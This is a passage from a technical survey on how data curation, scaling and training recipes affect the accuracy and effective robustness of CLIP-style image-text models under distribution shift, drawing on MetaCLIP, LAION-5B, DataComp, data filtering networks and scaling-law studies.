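Without ImageNet-O, the two models average 31.6 and 31.5 percent under shift. CLIMP leads on ImageNetV2, but it is also more accurate on ImageNet. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 4.5 points when measured against the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues, compared with 4.2 for the transformer.

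The experiments also do not isolate the image encoder. Both models started from encoders already trained on ImageNet, and they used different language models for the captions. When Shabtay and colleagues paired both image encoders with the same language model, LLaMA, the Mamba encoder averaged 26.1 percent over 28 classification datasets and the transformer 27.3 percent. Accuracy was still rising at 12 million pairs, which they take as a sign that the advantage will persist with more data. However, they tested no larger training set and no image encoder above 87 million parameters.

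On shifts that keep ImageNet's classes, training data affects accuracy much more than the choice between these architectures does. CLIMP averages about 32 percent on the four shifted sets that keep those classes, while the ViT-B/16 trained on two billion LAION pairs averages 60 percent on those four sets plus ObjectNet.

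## How is web-scale training data curated, and what does better curation add?

The web supplies far more image and caption pairs than developers can use, and many are poor. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists mismatched captions, boilerplate text, spam and duplicates among the usual faults. Better curation could raise accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted images, as any improvement in a classifier tends to do. It could also raise effective robustness. Published results often don't distinguish between these two effects.

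### A list of search terms with a cap on each

OpenAI never released CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs, but its researchers described how they collected them. They listed about 500,000 search terms, looked for pairs whose text contained a term, and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The search used only the text.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, turned this description into a published procedure called MetaCLIP:

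1. Build the list. Theirs has 251,465 words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, 100,646 two-word phrases whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict, 61,235 titles of frequently viewed Wikipedia articles, and all 86,654 concepts in WordNet, a database of English word meanings.
2. Look for the terms in every caption of a large pool, and drop the captions that contain none. About half of the English pairs survive.
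3. Count the captions that match each term. Call the count for term e nₑ.
4. Let each term in a caption select the pair with probability min(1, t/nₑ), where t is the cap. Keep the pair if at least one term selects it.

A pair therefore stays in the training set with probability

P(keep) = 1 − Πₑ (1 − min(1, t/nₑ)),

where the product runs over all the terms in its caption. In the pool that Xu and colleagues used, 54 million captions contain "photo". Suppose that 80,000 contain "goldfish" and 12,000 contain "axolotl" (both numbers are invented), and that the cap is 20,000.

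| Caption | Chance from "photo" | Chance from the animal's name | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "photo" | 0.04% | – | 0.04% |
| "goldfish photo" | 0.04% | 25% | 25% |
| "axolotl photo" | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |

The cap limits how many pairs are selected through each term, not how many captions contain it. A caption with both "photo" and "goldfish" can be selected through "goldfish", so the final set must hold far more captions with the word "photo" than the 20,000 that Xu and colleagues mention.

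Without a cap, a few common words would dominate. About 16,000 terms, 3 percent of the list, account for roughly 95 percent of all matches, and the most frequent include "of" and "in". Another 114,000 terms have no matches.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each curation step by training the same network, a ViT-B/32, for the same number of training steps on different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

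| Training data | Pairs | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pairs | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
| English captions | 400 million | 57.4 |
| Captions that match the list, no cap | 400 million | 60.8 |
| Captions that match the list, no cap | 1.6 billion | 61.9 |
| Captions that match the list, with the cap | 400 million | 65.5 |
| OpenAI's own data | 400 million | 63.4 |

The cap adds 4.7 points at equal size, more than the matching does. Four times as much uncapped data adds only about one point.

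The gains are uneven across tasks. Compared with training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs, the capped set raised accuracy on bird species from 50.8 to 63.4 percent but lowered it on car models from 77.0 to 70.7 percent, perhaps because the web has so many pictures of cars for sale. None of the 26 tasks in this comparison is a shifted version of ImageNet, so the results support a claim about accuracy but not one about effective robustness.

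*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that text-based selection would balance the images only if captions described them perfectly, and gives "click to enlarge" as an example of a caption that doesn't. The paper therefore also groups the images into clusters by appearance and samples from the clusters. This second step could matter for natural shifts, because limiting how many captions contain "goldfish" doesn't balance photographs of goldfish against cartoons of them.

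More recent projects have adapted the search list to narrower subjects. *MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the MetaCLIP cap to microscope images, with a limit of 5,000 for each combination of cell line and cell structure. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a collection of 32.7 million images built from databases of named things and their relations. A ViT-B/32 trained on it reaches 61.5 percent on ImageNet, close to the 63.4 percent of OpenAI's model, with about 1/22 of the training computation. It scores 3 points higher than OpenAI's model on ImageNet's 410 classes of living things and 5 points lower on the other 590. A well-chosen list can therefore greatly reduce training computation, but it mainly helps with the subjects it covers well.

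### A threshold on image-caption similarity

LAION, a non-profit research group, took a different route to a public dataset of comparable quality. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the procedure:

1. Extract image addresses from Common Crawl, together with the alt text, the description that a web page supplies in case the image can't be displayed.
2. Detect the language of each text.
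3. Download the images. Drop pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data.
4. Encode the image and the text with an existing CLIP model, and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Drop English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26.

The last step removed around 90 percent of 50 billion candidates and left almost 6 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

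This threshold checks whether the text fits the image, which a search list can't do, but it can't balance common subjects against rare ones. Simple rules like this also discard useful data. For example, Xu and colleagues note that a five-character minimum removes the caption "dog".

A larger concern is that the threshold applies to another model's similarity scores. LAION used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to score English pairs, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the dataset as an imitation of OpenAI's data that still relies on the original model as a filter. If that model fails to recognise an unusual drawing, it may give the drawing and its correct caption a low score, and the filter will remove the pair. A model trained on the remaining data then sees fewer examples of the images that the filter model recognises poorly.

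### Duplicates

The same product photo or news picture can appear on thousands of web pages. Duplicates waste training steps. They also disrupt contrastive training when two copies land in one batch, because the loss treats each copy's caption as a mismatch for the other. FLYP has the same problem when a batch contains two images of teapots.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built balanced datasets in which rare samples appeared many times. Training diverged, and they suspect the model was contrasting samples with copies of themselves. MetaCLIP's cap avoids this risk because it removes examples of common subjects and never repeats rare ones.

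Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing addresses and captions. Finding near-duplicates, such as cropped or recompressed copies, requires comparing image vectors. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion images would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. A common solution is to cluster the vectors first and compare only within clusters. With 100,000 clusters of equal size, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 100,000.

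Developers can use the same tools to remove copies of test images from the training data, which protects the evaluation but doesn't improve the training set.

### Networks trained to select data

A threshold on CLIP similarity already uses a neural network as a filter. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network trained specifically for filtering could do better. They trained a small CLIP model on a modest amount of good data, used it to score every image-text pair in a large web pool, and trained the final model on the highest-scoring pairs.

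Using a more accurate classifier doesn't improve such a filter. Across many CLIP models, Fang and colleagues found no correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and the quality of the data it selects. One model with ImageNet accuracy 30 points lower than OpenAI's filtered data just as well.

The quality of a filter's training data matters more than the filter's ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions and gradually replaced these with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but even a small share of unfiltered pairs made the data they selected only slightly better than unfiltered data.

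The type of filter also matters. A ViT-B/32 trained on an unfiltered pool of 128 million image-text pairs reached 17.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Filtering the same pool with a ResNet-34 trained to distinguish ImageNet photographs from other web images raised accuracy to 24.2 percent, while filtering it with a CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions raised accuracy to 28.9 percent. The CLIP filter may have done better because it scores how well an image and its text match, without assuming what a good image looks like.

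For their best filter, Fang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on 357 million image-text pairs with human-verified captions, starting from OpenAI's weights. They then fine-tuned it on two captioning datasets and on ImageNet. The filter selected the top 15 percent of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs to create the dataset DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and a larger ViT-H/14 trained on a selection from 42 billion pairs reached 84.4 percent. Training the filter took less than 1/50 as much compute as training the CLIP models.

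### DataComp as a controlled test

Comparisons between these datasets are hard to interpret when the models also differ in size, training time or source of data. DataComp holds these constant and varies only which training data is selected. Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion candidate image-text pairs in Common Crawl and downloaded 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images, then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random as a common pool. Participants choose a subset, train a CLIP model on it with fixed code, and test the model on 38 evaluation sets without further training.

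There are four scales, from 12.8 million pairs with a ViT-B/32 to 12.8 billion with a ViT-L/14. At each scale, the model processes a fixed number of pairs during training, counting repeats, regardless of the subset's size. At the largest scale, it goes through a subset of 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. One training run takes between 4 and roughly 40,000 GPU hours.

Gadre and colleagues tried several filters:

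- *Similarity* keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the highest image-caption similarity, as measured by OpenAI's ViT-L/14.
- *Image-based* drops non-English and very short captions and sorts the remaining images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors. It then finds the nearest cluster for every ImageNet training image and keeps only the clusters found in this way.
- *Combined* keeps the pairs that pass both filters.

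The table shows their results at the two largest scales, along with those for LAION's rules. The shifted sets are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-O. The average isn't a pure measure of accuracy under shift, because ImageNet-O tests something else.

| Pairs seen in training | Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet (%) | Six shifted sets (%) | All 38 sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
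| 1.28 billion | None | 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 37.8 | 43.7 |
| 1.28 billion | LAION's rules | 130 million | 55.3 | 45.3 | 50.1 |
| 1.28 billion | Similarity | 384 million | 57.8 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| 1.28 billion | Image-based | 293 million | 57.2 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| 1.28 billion | Combined | 140 million | 63.1 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| 12.8 billion | None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| 12.8 billion | LAION's rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
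| 12.8 billion | Similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| 12.8 billion | Combined | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 67.9 | 66.3 |

Every filter beats no filtering on all three measures. The gain comes from which pairs the filter keeps, not from having fewer of them, since a model trained on a random quarter of the 1.28 billion pairs reaches 44.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, slightly less than one trained on the whole pool.

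Curation does not raise accuracy everywhere. At the largest scale, LAION's rules give better results than the combined filter on retrieval, where the model must match images to their captions. On five of the 38 sets, including two that test estimating the distance to an object and two with patches of tumour tissue, accuracy stays close to chance whatever the filter. With the smallest pool, the combined filter does worse than filtering by similarity alone, probably because it leaves too few pairs.

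At the largest scale, the combined filter produces a dataset called DataComp-1B. The ViT-L/14 trained on it reaches 79.2 percent on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at equal compute. OpenAI's best model, which takes larger images, reaches 76.2 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the model used here. Much of DataComp-1B's lead seems to depend on having more pairs. When Gadre and colleagues restricted a similar selection to 400 million pairs, the size of OpenAI's dataset, the model trained on it led by only 0.8 points on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

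### Along the trend or above it?

Gadre and colleagues plot ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under shift for models trained on web data filtered in different ways, and describe the result as one reliable trend. This trend lies above the one for ImageNet-trained models, so all these web-trained models have positive effective robustness in the usual sense. The published tables also allow a stricter test of whether better filters raise models above the trend for unfiltered web data.

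A line through the two unfiltered models in the table above can serve as the reference:

logit(accuracy under shift) ≈ 0.85 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.36.

The line also predicts the accuracy of other unfiltered models fairly well. For the model trained on a random tenth of the 1.28 billion pairs, it predicts 35.2 percent accuracy under shift, and the measured value is 35.0 percent. For the model trained on the pool of 128 million pairs, it predicts 15.9 percent, and the measured value is 15.2 percent. The next table applies the line to the filtered models. It includes two more filters that Gadre and colleagues tested. One keeps all English captions, and the other keeps English captions that contain a class name from the larger ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes.

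| Pairs seen in training | Filter | ImageNet (%) | Six shifted sets (%) | On the unfiltered trend (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | English captions | 50.0 | 41.4 | 41.1 | +0.3 |
| 1.28 billion | Class names in captions | 56.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 | +0.3 |
| 1.28 billion | LAION's rules | 55.3 | 45.3 | 45.6 | −0.3 |
| 1.28 billion | Similarity | 57.8 | 47.4 | 47.7 | −0.3 |
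| 1.28 billion | Image-based | 57.2 | 45.4 | 47.2 | −1.8 |
| 1.28 billion | Combined | 63.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 | −1.6 |
| 12.8 billion | LAION's rules | 75.5 | 63.7 | 64.5 | −0.8 |
| 12.8 billion | Similarity | 76.4 | 65.5 | 65.4 | +0.1 |
| 12.8 billion | Combined | 79.2 | 67.9 | 68.5 | −0.6 |

None of these filters lifts a model more than 0.3 points above the unfiltered trend, which is too little to count as a gain. The combined filter still raises accuracy under shift by 13 points at the smaller scale and by 6.7 at the larger one. Filtering therefore has high relative robustness but adds almost no effective robustness, because it moves models along the trend of web-trained models.

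The exact differences depend on the reference line. Drawing the line through the smallest random subset and the whole pool of 1.28 billion pairs, which keeps the architecture fixed, would make the differences for the filters at that scale up to 0.8 points lower. Smaller networks trained on as many pairs as the ViT-L/14 also fall below the line, by up to 4 points, so only models of the same size are comparable.

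The three sizes of model that Gadre and colleagues trained on DataComp-1B can be compared with OpenAI's models in this way. The fourth column gives the gain under shift that the line predicts from the ImageNet gain.

| Model | Gain on ImageNet from DataComp-1B (points) | Gain on the six shifted sets (points) | Gain predicted by the line (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.5 | +1.1 |
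| ViT-B/16 | +5.2 | +4.9 | +5.1 | −0.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.0 | −1.0 |

DataComp-1B gives better models at every size, but the last column is positive for some network sizes and negative for others. These figures don't show a consistent gain in effective robustness.

### Do filters that use ImageNet favour ImageNet?

The two filters furthest below the trend at the smaller scale both select web images that resemble ImageNet's. The same bias appears in a direct comparison that doesn't rely on the trend line. The image-based filter scores higher than the class-name filter on ImageNet (57.2 versus 56.1 percent) but lower on the shifted sets (45.4 versus 46.5 percent). This is probably because ImageNet has few drawings and paintings, so web images chosen to resemble it also include few.

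A stronger preference for ImageNet-like images increases the bias. In one experiment with 128 million pairs, Gadre and colleagues drew images from cluster i with a probability proportional to sᵢ^α, where sᵢ is the number of ImageNet images in the cluster. With α = 0.5, the model reached 26.9 percent on ImageNet and 19.6 percent under shift. A model trained on data selected with a basic filter for language, caption length and image size was almost as accurate under shift, at 19.3 percent, but reached only 22.6 percent on ImageNet.

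Learned filters can also favor images that resemble ImageNet. Fang and colleagues tested their filter with and without its final fine-tuning, training a ViT-B/16 on 1.28 billion samples each time. Fine-tuning the filter raised the new model's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4 to 67.8 percent and its average on the shifted sets from 50.8 to 54.0 percent. That is a gain of 3.2 points under shift, while the trend for unfiltered data predicts 5.0. The fine-tuning data included two captioning datasets as well as ImageNet, so ImageNet may not account for the whole difference.

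ImageNet-based selection is still useful to a developer who wants the most accurate model, because it raises accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted images. But it also makes the ImageNet score overstate the model's general accuracy. Xu and colleagues used their general-purpose list to select a billion pairs from DataComp's pool. A ViT-L/14 trained on those pairs scored 76.7 percent on ImageNet, 2.5 points below the model trained on DataComp-1B. Part of that difference may reflect how closely DataComp-1B's selection follows ImageNet, although the training settings also differ.

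Even the general-purpose lists aren't fully independent of the test. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, and the lists from OpenAI and from Xu and colleagues include every WordNet concept. Each ImageNet class therefore has its own search term, which can contribute up to 20,000 image-text pairs.

### Selecting kinds of image instead of better pairs

Most of these filters select images with captions that fit or subjects that matter. A few results in DataComp show the effect of selecting a different *kind* of image. Gadre and colleagues trained models on parts of a Shutterstock collection, with the same architecture and 1.28 billion samples as before.

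| Training images | ImageNet (%) | Six shifted sets (%) | On the unfiltered trend (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 48.5 | 30.4 | 39.9 | −9.5 |
| Vector graphics only | 12.6 | 22.3 | 11.9 | +10.4 |
| The whole collection | 50.0 | 41.2 | 41.1 | +0.1 |

Training on the whole collection instead of only its photographs adds 1.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 10.8 under shift. The whole collection has 106 million images and the photographs number 58 million, but size is unlikely to explain the larger gain under shift, because models trained on random subsets of DataComp's pool stay close to the trend. The model trained on vector graphics is more accurate on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, presumably because those sets include sketches and cartoons.

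Curation can therefore change effective robustness by about ten points if it adds or removes whole kinds of image. Removing poor captions leaves the mix of photographs and drawings roughly the same, which would explain why it has so little effect. The training data behind the Shutterstock results included drawings, so those results don't show that a model has become better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of image.

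### Curation for labelled training

Feuer, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SELECT*, compared curation methods for ordinary classifiers trained on labels. They built five alternatives to ImageNet's training set, each with about a million images for the same classes, and trained identical networks on each. ImageNet's own curation relied on people to check the labels and is expensive. OpenImages also has human labels, but its images come from the web without further selection. The other four sets are cheaper:

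- *Image search* takes the LAION images whose CLIP vectors are closest to those of ImageNet's training images.
- *Text search* takes the LAION images that best match each class name.
- *Generated from images* uses a diffusion model to make a new version of each ImageNet image.
- *Generated from names* uses a diffusion model to make images from the class names.

The natural shifts in the table are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The last column gives a rough baseline, which is the accuracy under shift that the ImageNet-trained network would have if random guesses replaced enough of its answers to lower its ImageNet accuracy to the other network's.

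| Training set | Images (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Natural shifts (%) | ImageNet-trained network with guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 | 77.9 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| LAION, image search | 0.8 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 25.6 |
| LAION, text search | 1.0 | 55.7 | 26.0 | 23.9 |
| OpenImages | 1.2 | 42.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| Generated from images | 1.2 | 25.2 | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Generated from names | 1.2 | 23.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

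ImageNet's costly curation remains the best of the six on both measures. Part of its lead on the ImageNet validation set comes from the fact that only the ImageNet training set was produced by the same process as that test. But it also leads by more than 7 points on the natural shifts, where it has less of this advantage. The main exception is fine-tuning on 11 other tasks, where the network trained on OpenImages averages 44.1 percent and the one trained on ImageNet averages 41.2 percent.

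The text-search and OpenImages networks do better than the yardstick. Since guessing already produces some effective robustness, these two networks probably have more effective robustness than an ordinary ImageNet model with equally low accuracy. However, their relative robustness is negative, so they aren't useful replacements. The image-search network falls below the yardstick and does worse under shift than the text-search network, although it is more accurate on ImageNet. This matches the pattern in DataComp. Feuer and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a search based only on ImageNet's images can't produce anything more diverse than ImageNet.

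OpenImages shows that human labels aren't enough for good curation. By Feuer and colleagues' measure, 73 percent of its classes have too few images, compared with none in ImageNet. They identify these sparse classes as the main cause of the low accuracy of models trained on OpenImages. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that limiting common subjects helps.

Mixing in OpenImages data improved accuracy under shift when no class was short of images. In a test with 100 classes, Feuer and colleagues compared training on 125,000 ImageNet images with training on a mixture of about the same size, 38 percent of which came from OpenImages. The mixture lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 85.3 to 82.5 percent but raised average accuracy under shift from 40.6 to 43.1 percent.

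## Does the gap keep shrinking as data and models grow?

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs, and the largest training set since then has 100 billion. Whether adding data and computation is enough to close the gap depends on how fast errors fall on each shifted test set compared with ImageNet.

### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources spent on training it. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, fitted one to open CLIP models:

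E = β · C^α,

where E is the error rate, C is the amount of computation, β is a constant and α is a negative exponent. Taking logarithms gives ln E = ln β + α · ln C, a straight line with slope α. They fitted it as follows:

1. Train CLIP models of different sizes, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-g/14, on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION. Each run processes 3, 13 or 34 billion samples, counting repeats.
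2. Multiply the number of operations per sample by the number of samples to get each model's compute.
3. Divide the range of compute into bins and keep only the best model in each, so that poorly balanced runs don't affect the fit.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of compute and error.

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^α. The shifted sets here are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

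| Training data | Exponent on ImageNet | Exponent on the five shifted sets | Drop in ImageNet error from 10 times the compute | Drop in error under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 22% | 26% |
| OpenAI's data | −0.16 | −0.24 | 31% | 42% |

The two groups of models share their architectures and most of their training recipe. Cherti and colleagues used larger batches than OpenAI, but in control runs this changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so they suspect that the training data explains the different exponents. LAION-trained models improve faster at matching images to captions, with an exponent of −0.08 on one standard test, against −0.05 for OpenAI's. OpenAI's search terms may have produced a collection closer to ImageNet, while LAION's similarity threshold may suit caption matching. But OpenAI's exponents are less certain because the main comparison includes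 only three of its models.

### What ten times the compute would do

The LAION-trained model with the most total compute, a ViT-H/14, has an error rate of 22.0 percent on ImageNet and an average of 28.9 percent on the shifted sets.

| | Measured (%) | With 10 times the compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| Average error on the five shifted sets | 28.9 | 21.4 |
| Difference (points) | 6.8 | 4.3 |

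The gap shrinks by about 2.5 points. More than half of this would happen even if both exponents were −0.11, because two errors that fall by the same percentage also move closer together. The rest comes from the slightly steeper exponent for shifted images. Because the exponents are rounded to −0.11 and −0.13, the final gap could be anywhere from 3.9 to 4.7 points.

On the same assumptions, the two errors would become equal only after compute had grown about 700,000-fold, which is far outside the range of any fit. The ViT-H/14 took about 230,000 GPU hours to train, so a tenfold increase alone would require about 2.3 million GPU hours, twice the total for all the models in the study.

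Three of the shifted sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so the difference in the table also isn't strictly a gap. The scores on the individual sets are less encouraging. The next table compares the smallest and largest of the models that Cherti and colleagues trained on 2 billion pairs for 34 billion samples. The larger model used 26 times as much compute.

| Test set | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-H/14 (%) | Gain (points) |
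|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.5 | 78.0 | +11.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.2 | 70.8 | +12.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.7 | 66.6 | +12.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.5 | 89.3 | +12.9 |
| ObjectNet | 48.8 | 69.7 | +20.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 25.4 | 59.2 | +33.8 |

The average accuracy gap between ImageNet and the shifted sets falls from 14.0 to 6.8 points. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet account for almost 90% of that reduction. The gap shrinks only from 8.3 to 7.2 points on ImageNetV2 and from 12.8 to 11.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets with all 1,000 classes.

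On ImageNetV2, even this small reduction is what the baseline trend predicts for more accurate models. Effective robustness, or accuracy above that trend, stays roughly constant as the models grow. Measured against the logit baseline of Andreassen and colleagues, it is 4.6 points for the ViT-B/32, 4.8 and 4.7 for the two sizes in between, and 4.5 for the ViT-H/14.

Network size and data size also have different effects. A ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million pairs reaches 64.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet and averages 54.2 percent under shift. A ViT-B/32 trained on 2 billion pairs, with the same number of samples seen, reaches 66.5 and 52.5 percent. The larger network is more accurate under shift, despite far less varied data and lower ImageNet accuracy. It also used 12 times the compute, so this comparison doesn't show that small datasets are better.

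### Why the best filter depends on compute

More compute helps less once a model has seen the same training data many times. When Cherti and colleagues extended the ViT-L/14's training from 13 to 34 billion samples, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.1 points with a dataset of 2 billion image-text pairs, but by only 0.9 points with one of 80 million. By 13 billion samples, the model had already seen the smaller dataset more than 160 times.

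This creates a problem for strict filters, which leave a small, clean set that a long training run must repeat. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied the trade-off with a ViT-B/32 and DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. A filter like LAION's, which keeps about a tenth of the pool, raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points when training ran for 128 million samples. The advantage shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million samples, or about 35 passes through the filtered set, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

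To predict where such reversals occur, they start from a scaling law for error after n samples:

error = a · n^b + d,

where d is the error that no amount of training removes. The more negative b is, the more useful the data. They ranked the pool with a quality score that compares image and caption after masking any text in the picture. The best tenth had b = −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had b = −0.10. They then assume that repetition weakens b exponentially:

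b on pass k + 1 = b · (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repeats that halves its value. If τ were 4 (an invented number), the best tenth would start at −0.18 and reach −0.09 on its fifth pass. At that point, fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth, at −0.10, would teach the model more. In their fitted curves, the best data loses its lead at about this stage, after the fourth pass.

For ImageNet accuracy, the fitted law recommends the following for this pool:

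| Samples seen in training | Best share of the pool to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | 20% |
| More than 350 million | 30% |

Goyal, Maini and colleagues estimated these curves from models trained on each tenth separately, then checked them against models trained on the combinations. The exact thresholds may not carry over to larger pools. A set ten times as large offers about a hundred times as many comparisons between images and captions, so it may lose value more slowly when repeated. The combined DataComp filter at the largest scale repeats its pairs only about nine times, well below the 35 repeats at which filtering backfired here.

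These experiments measure accuracy, not effective robustness, which the quality filters in DataComp had barely changed.

### Rare concepts improve slowly

A larger crawl brings more pictures of everything, but some things remain rare. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tasks appear in five training sets. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture.

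Zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f.

Suppose b, the gain from each tenfold increase in a concept's training pairs, is 5 points (an invented value). A concept with 1,000 training pairs then needs 10,000 to gain 5 points and a million to gain 15. The pattern held for CLIP models with different architectures and training sets. It also held after the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets were removed from a collection of 200 million, and in models trained entirely on generated images and captions.

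If a dataset grows tenfold without changing its proportions, every concept appears ten times as often, so under the formula each gains the same b points. The gap between a rare concept and a common one therefore stays the same until the common one approaches its ceiling. Closing the gap sooner requires deliberately adding examples of rare concepts or using a model that learns more from each example.

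Rare shifts may follow the same rule. Sketches of axolotls are rare, for example, and a model may need exponentially more of them for each further gain. This is a conjecture because Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts, not combinations of an object with a style or viewpoint. Models can also transfer some of what they learn from axolotl photographs and from sketches of other animals, which would make the rule too pessimistic.

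They also built a test set called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 images with labels checked by hand. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrows as models improve. However, the two sets have different classes, and the gap reflects difficulty as well as rarity, since telling one kingbird from another is hard even with plenty of examples.

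### One hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of data size so far in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removed harmful images and personal information, and applied no quality or language filter. They trained the same models on the full set and on random subsets of 1 and 10 billion pairs. To vary the number of different pairs while keeping compute fixed, they trained every model in the main comparison on 100 billion samples, repeating the smallest set 100 times and using the full set once.

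The table gives error rates for the largest model, a ViT-H/14. In the location tasks, the model predicts the country where a photograph was taken, given ten labelled examples for each country.

| Task | Error with 1 billion pairs (%) | With 10 billion (%) | With 100 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100, zero-shot | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO image | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
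| Country of a household photograph (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Country of an object photograph (GeoDE) | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street), zero-shot | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Objects from different regions (GeoDE), zero-shot | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |

Going from 10 to 100 billion training examples made a significant difference on the cultural tasks (p = 0.002) but not on the standard Western-centred tasks overall (p = 0.9). Retrieval also improved more in languages that are rare on the web, such as Telugu (less than 0.04 percent of the data), than in common ones.

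Wang and colleagues conclude that this scale is vital for inclusive models, but the evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others. The largest gains, of 3 to 5 points, are in guessing where a photograph comes from. Recognising objects in photographs from different regions is closer to a test of accuracy under shift, and those gains are 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues report no scores on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or the other shifted versions of ImageNet, so their results don't show whether the gaps on those datasets would also stop shrinking.

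A filter chosen for its effect on ImageNet can remove the material that makes a very large crawl worth having. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to select 5 billion English image-text pairs. Training on these pairs gave better results on Western-centred tasks, but worse results on cultural ones, than training on an unfiltered English sample of the same size.

### Training changes at a fixed data size

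Some recent gains under shift come from changes to the training recipe rather than more data or better selection. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved CLIP's recipe step by step with a ViT-L/14, keeping the set of 2.3 billion pairs fixed and compute roughly constant. Their robustness score averages accuracy on ImageNet itself and the five shifted sets.

| Change | Gain on ImageNet (points) | Gain in the six-set average (points) |
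|---|---|---|
| Batches twice as large, with more samples | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| A different optimiser and higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Larger images at the end of training | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Relative position encoding | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Attention to combine the image's patches | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Total | +2.1 | +5.0 |

The new recipe raises accuracy on the five shifted sets by an average of 5.6 points. For comparison, going from a ViT-L/14 to a ViT-H/14 in Cherti and colleagues' study added 2.8 points on ImageNet and 3.6 under shift. The new recipe therefore helps under shift about twice as much as its ImageNet gain would suggest. Stronger augmentation added another 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues infer that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training can also improve robustness.

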